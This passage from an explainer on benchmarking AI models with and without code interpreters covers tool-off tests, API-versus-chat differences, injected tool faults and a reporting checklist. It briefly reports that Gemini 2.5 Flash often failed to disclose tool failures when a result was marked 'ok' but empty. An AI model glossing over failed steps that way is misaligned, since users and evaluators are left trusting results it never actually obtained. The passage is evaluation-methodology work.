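with L = 1.37 m, g = 9.81 m/s² and θ₀ = 0.66323 radians. The correct result is 2.4126 s, and any other answer is an arithmetic error.

A model can understand the physics and still score low without tools. Model A set up 90% of the problems correctly but scored only 45% without tools. Similarly, GPT-5 never solved the last part of CritPt's public example without code, but solved it in nine of ten attempts with code.

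To test this inference, the tester disconnects the interpreter and asks for a formula or a program instead of a number, then computes the number from whatever the model writes. If that number is right, the model's difficulty was in the calculation. The problems should be new, so that the model can't recall the formula from memory. Accepting either a formula or a program avoids penalising a model that knows the physics but writes poor code.

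Two models can get the same score by different methods. Models A and B have the same no-tools score for opposite reasons. Two models can also have the same with-tools score when one runs code on every problem and the other hardly ever does. To test for such differences, an evaluator can run both models in the no-tools and tools-required conditions and compare the results problem by problem, along with the execution logs from the tools-offered condition.

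Li and colleagues add a measure called tool supportedness, which checks whether the final answer matches something a tool returned. For mathematics, an equal number counts as a match. A large difference in this measure between two equally accurate models suggests that they work differently. But a matching number can't show that the answer came from the tool.

**A result from the API predicts how a chat product will behave.** However, OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra post that its test results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because of the system prompt and available tools. It also notes that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one developers get. The difference was larger with GPT-5. In ChatGPT, the name covered a system of reasoning and non-reasoning models with a router, while in the API it meant only the reasoning model. Developers could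 use ChatGPT's non-reasoning model under a separate name.

Safeguards can also differ between Claude Code and the programming interface. Claude Code switched from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on flagged questions. Through the programming interface, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the user got a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. The same question could therefore count as a success through one and a failure through the other.

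Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 22.9% when the testers graded those tasks normally, but 10.7% when they counted them all as failures. The first score reflects what a user of that set-up would get, and the second is a strict estimate of what Fable 5.1 did alone.

The only reliable test is to run the same problems through the chat product, each in a fresh session, and compare the paired results. The findings may become outdated, since companies often update their products.

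### When the tool fails or is missing

A good with-tools score is of limited use if the interpreter is often unavailable. If it fails on a share f of problems, the expected accuracy is

(1 − f) × accuracy with a working tool + f × accuracy with a broken tool

The no-tools score may be too high to use for the last term, because a model whose tool fails may do much worse than one that never had a tool. In the grade-school maths test described earlier, Qwen3-32B scored 91.4% with ordinary written reasoning, 75.8% with a working calculator and 50.9% with one that returned a placeholder. If the calculator failed on one problem in ten, the formula gives 73.3%. Using the no-tools score instead would give 77.4%, which is wrongly higher than the score with a calculator that always works.

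The way a tool fails also matters. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported failures honestly when the result carried an error status, but often did not when the result was marked "ok" and the value was missing. A harness should therefore return an explicit error for every failure. Losing the tool partway through a task may be even worse, as it was for the Qwen3 models that almost never completed the next step of a symbolic task without code.

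OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 describes the model as better at dealing with tool errors, but gives no figure. A physics test could measure this by adding four faults to a random share of trials:

- The interpreter returns an error message.
- The program appears to finish normally but returns nothing.
- The interpreter returns a believable wrong number.
- The interpreter works once and then disappears.

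If a model scores lower with one of these faults than with no tools, it is failing to fall back on written calculation.

A wrong number is the hardest fault to notice. For the pendulum released at 60 degrees, the harness could replace the correct period of 2.153 s with 2.368 s, which results from passing k instead of k² to SciPy's elliptic integral function. Python would almost never introduce this error, but a program written by the model could, so the test shows whether the model checks its results.

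The tester also has to count how often the model rejects correct output. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a model rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It will reject 8 wrong outputs and about 50 right ones, so only 14% of its rejections will be justified. The false alarms add a little time if the model responds by running a second program, but they lower the model's score if it replaces the output with a less accurate written calculation. *When to Trust Tools?* gives some reason for concern about such replacements, since models in that study often kept their own conclusion when it contradicted the tool.

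### A reporting checklist

Six items are enough for a reader to interpret a score and compare it with others. The examples use the 200-problem test from the section on paired results, and both the test and its settings are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Whether the tester offered, required or removed tools, and which tools and harness the model had | Python offered, with NumPy and SciPy; no web access; harness code published |
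| Call rate | Share of problems on which the model ran code | 70% |
| Both accuracies | Scores with and without tools, and an interval for the difference | 71% and 60%; gain of 4.5 to 17.5 points |
| Problems gained and lost | Number right only with tools, and number right only without | 34 gained, 12 lost |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, and limits on tokens, calls and time | High effort; 100,000 tokens, ten calls and five minutes per problem |
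| Logs | Whether others can read the replies and execution logs | Both published for all 400 trials |

A leaderboard with room for only one line per model could still print "71% with Python, 60% without".
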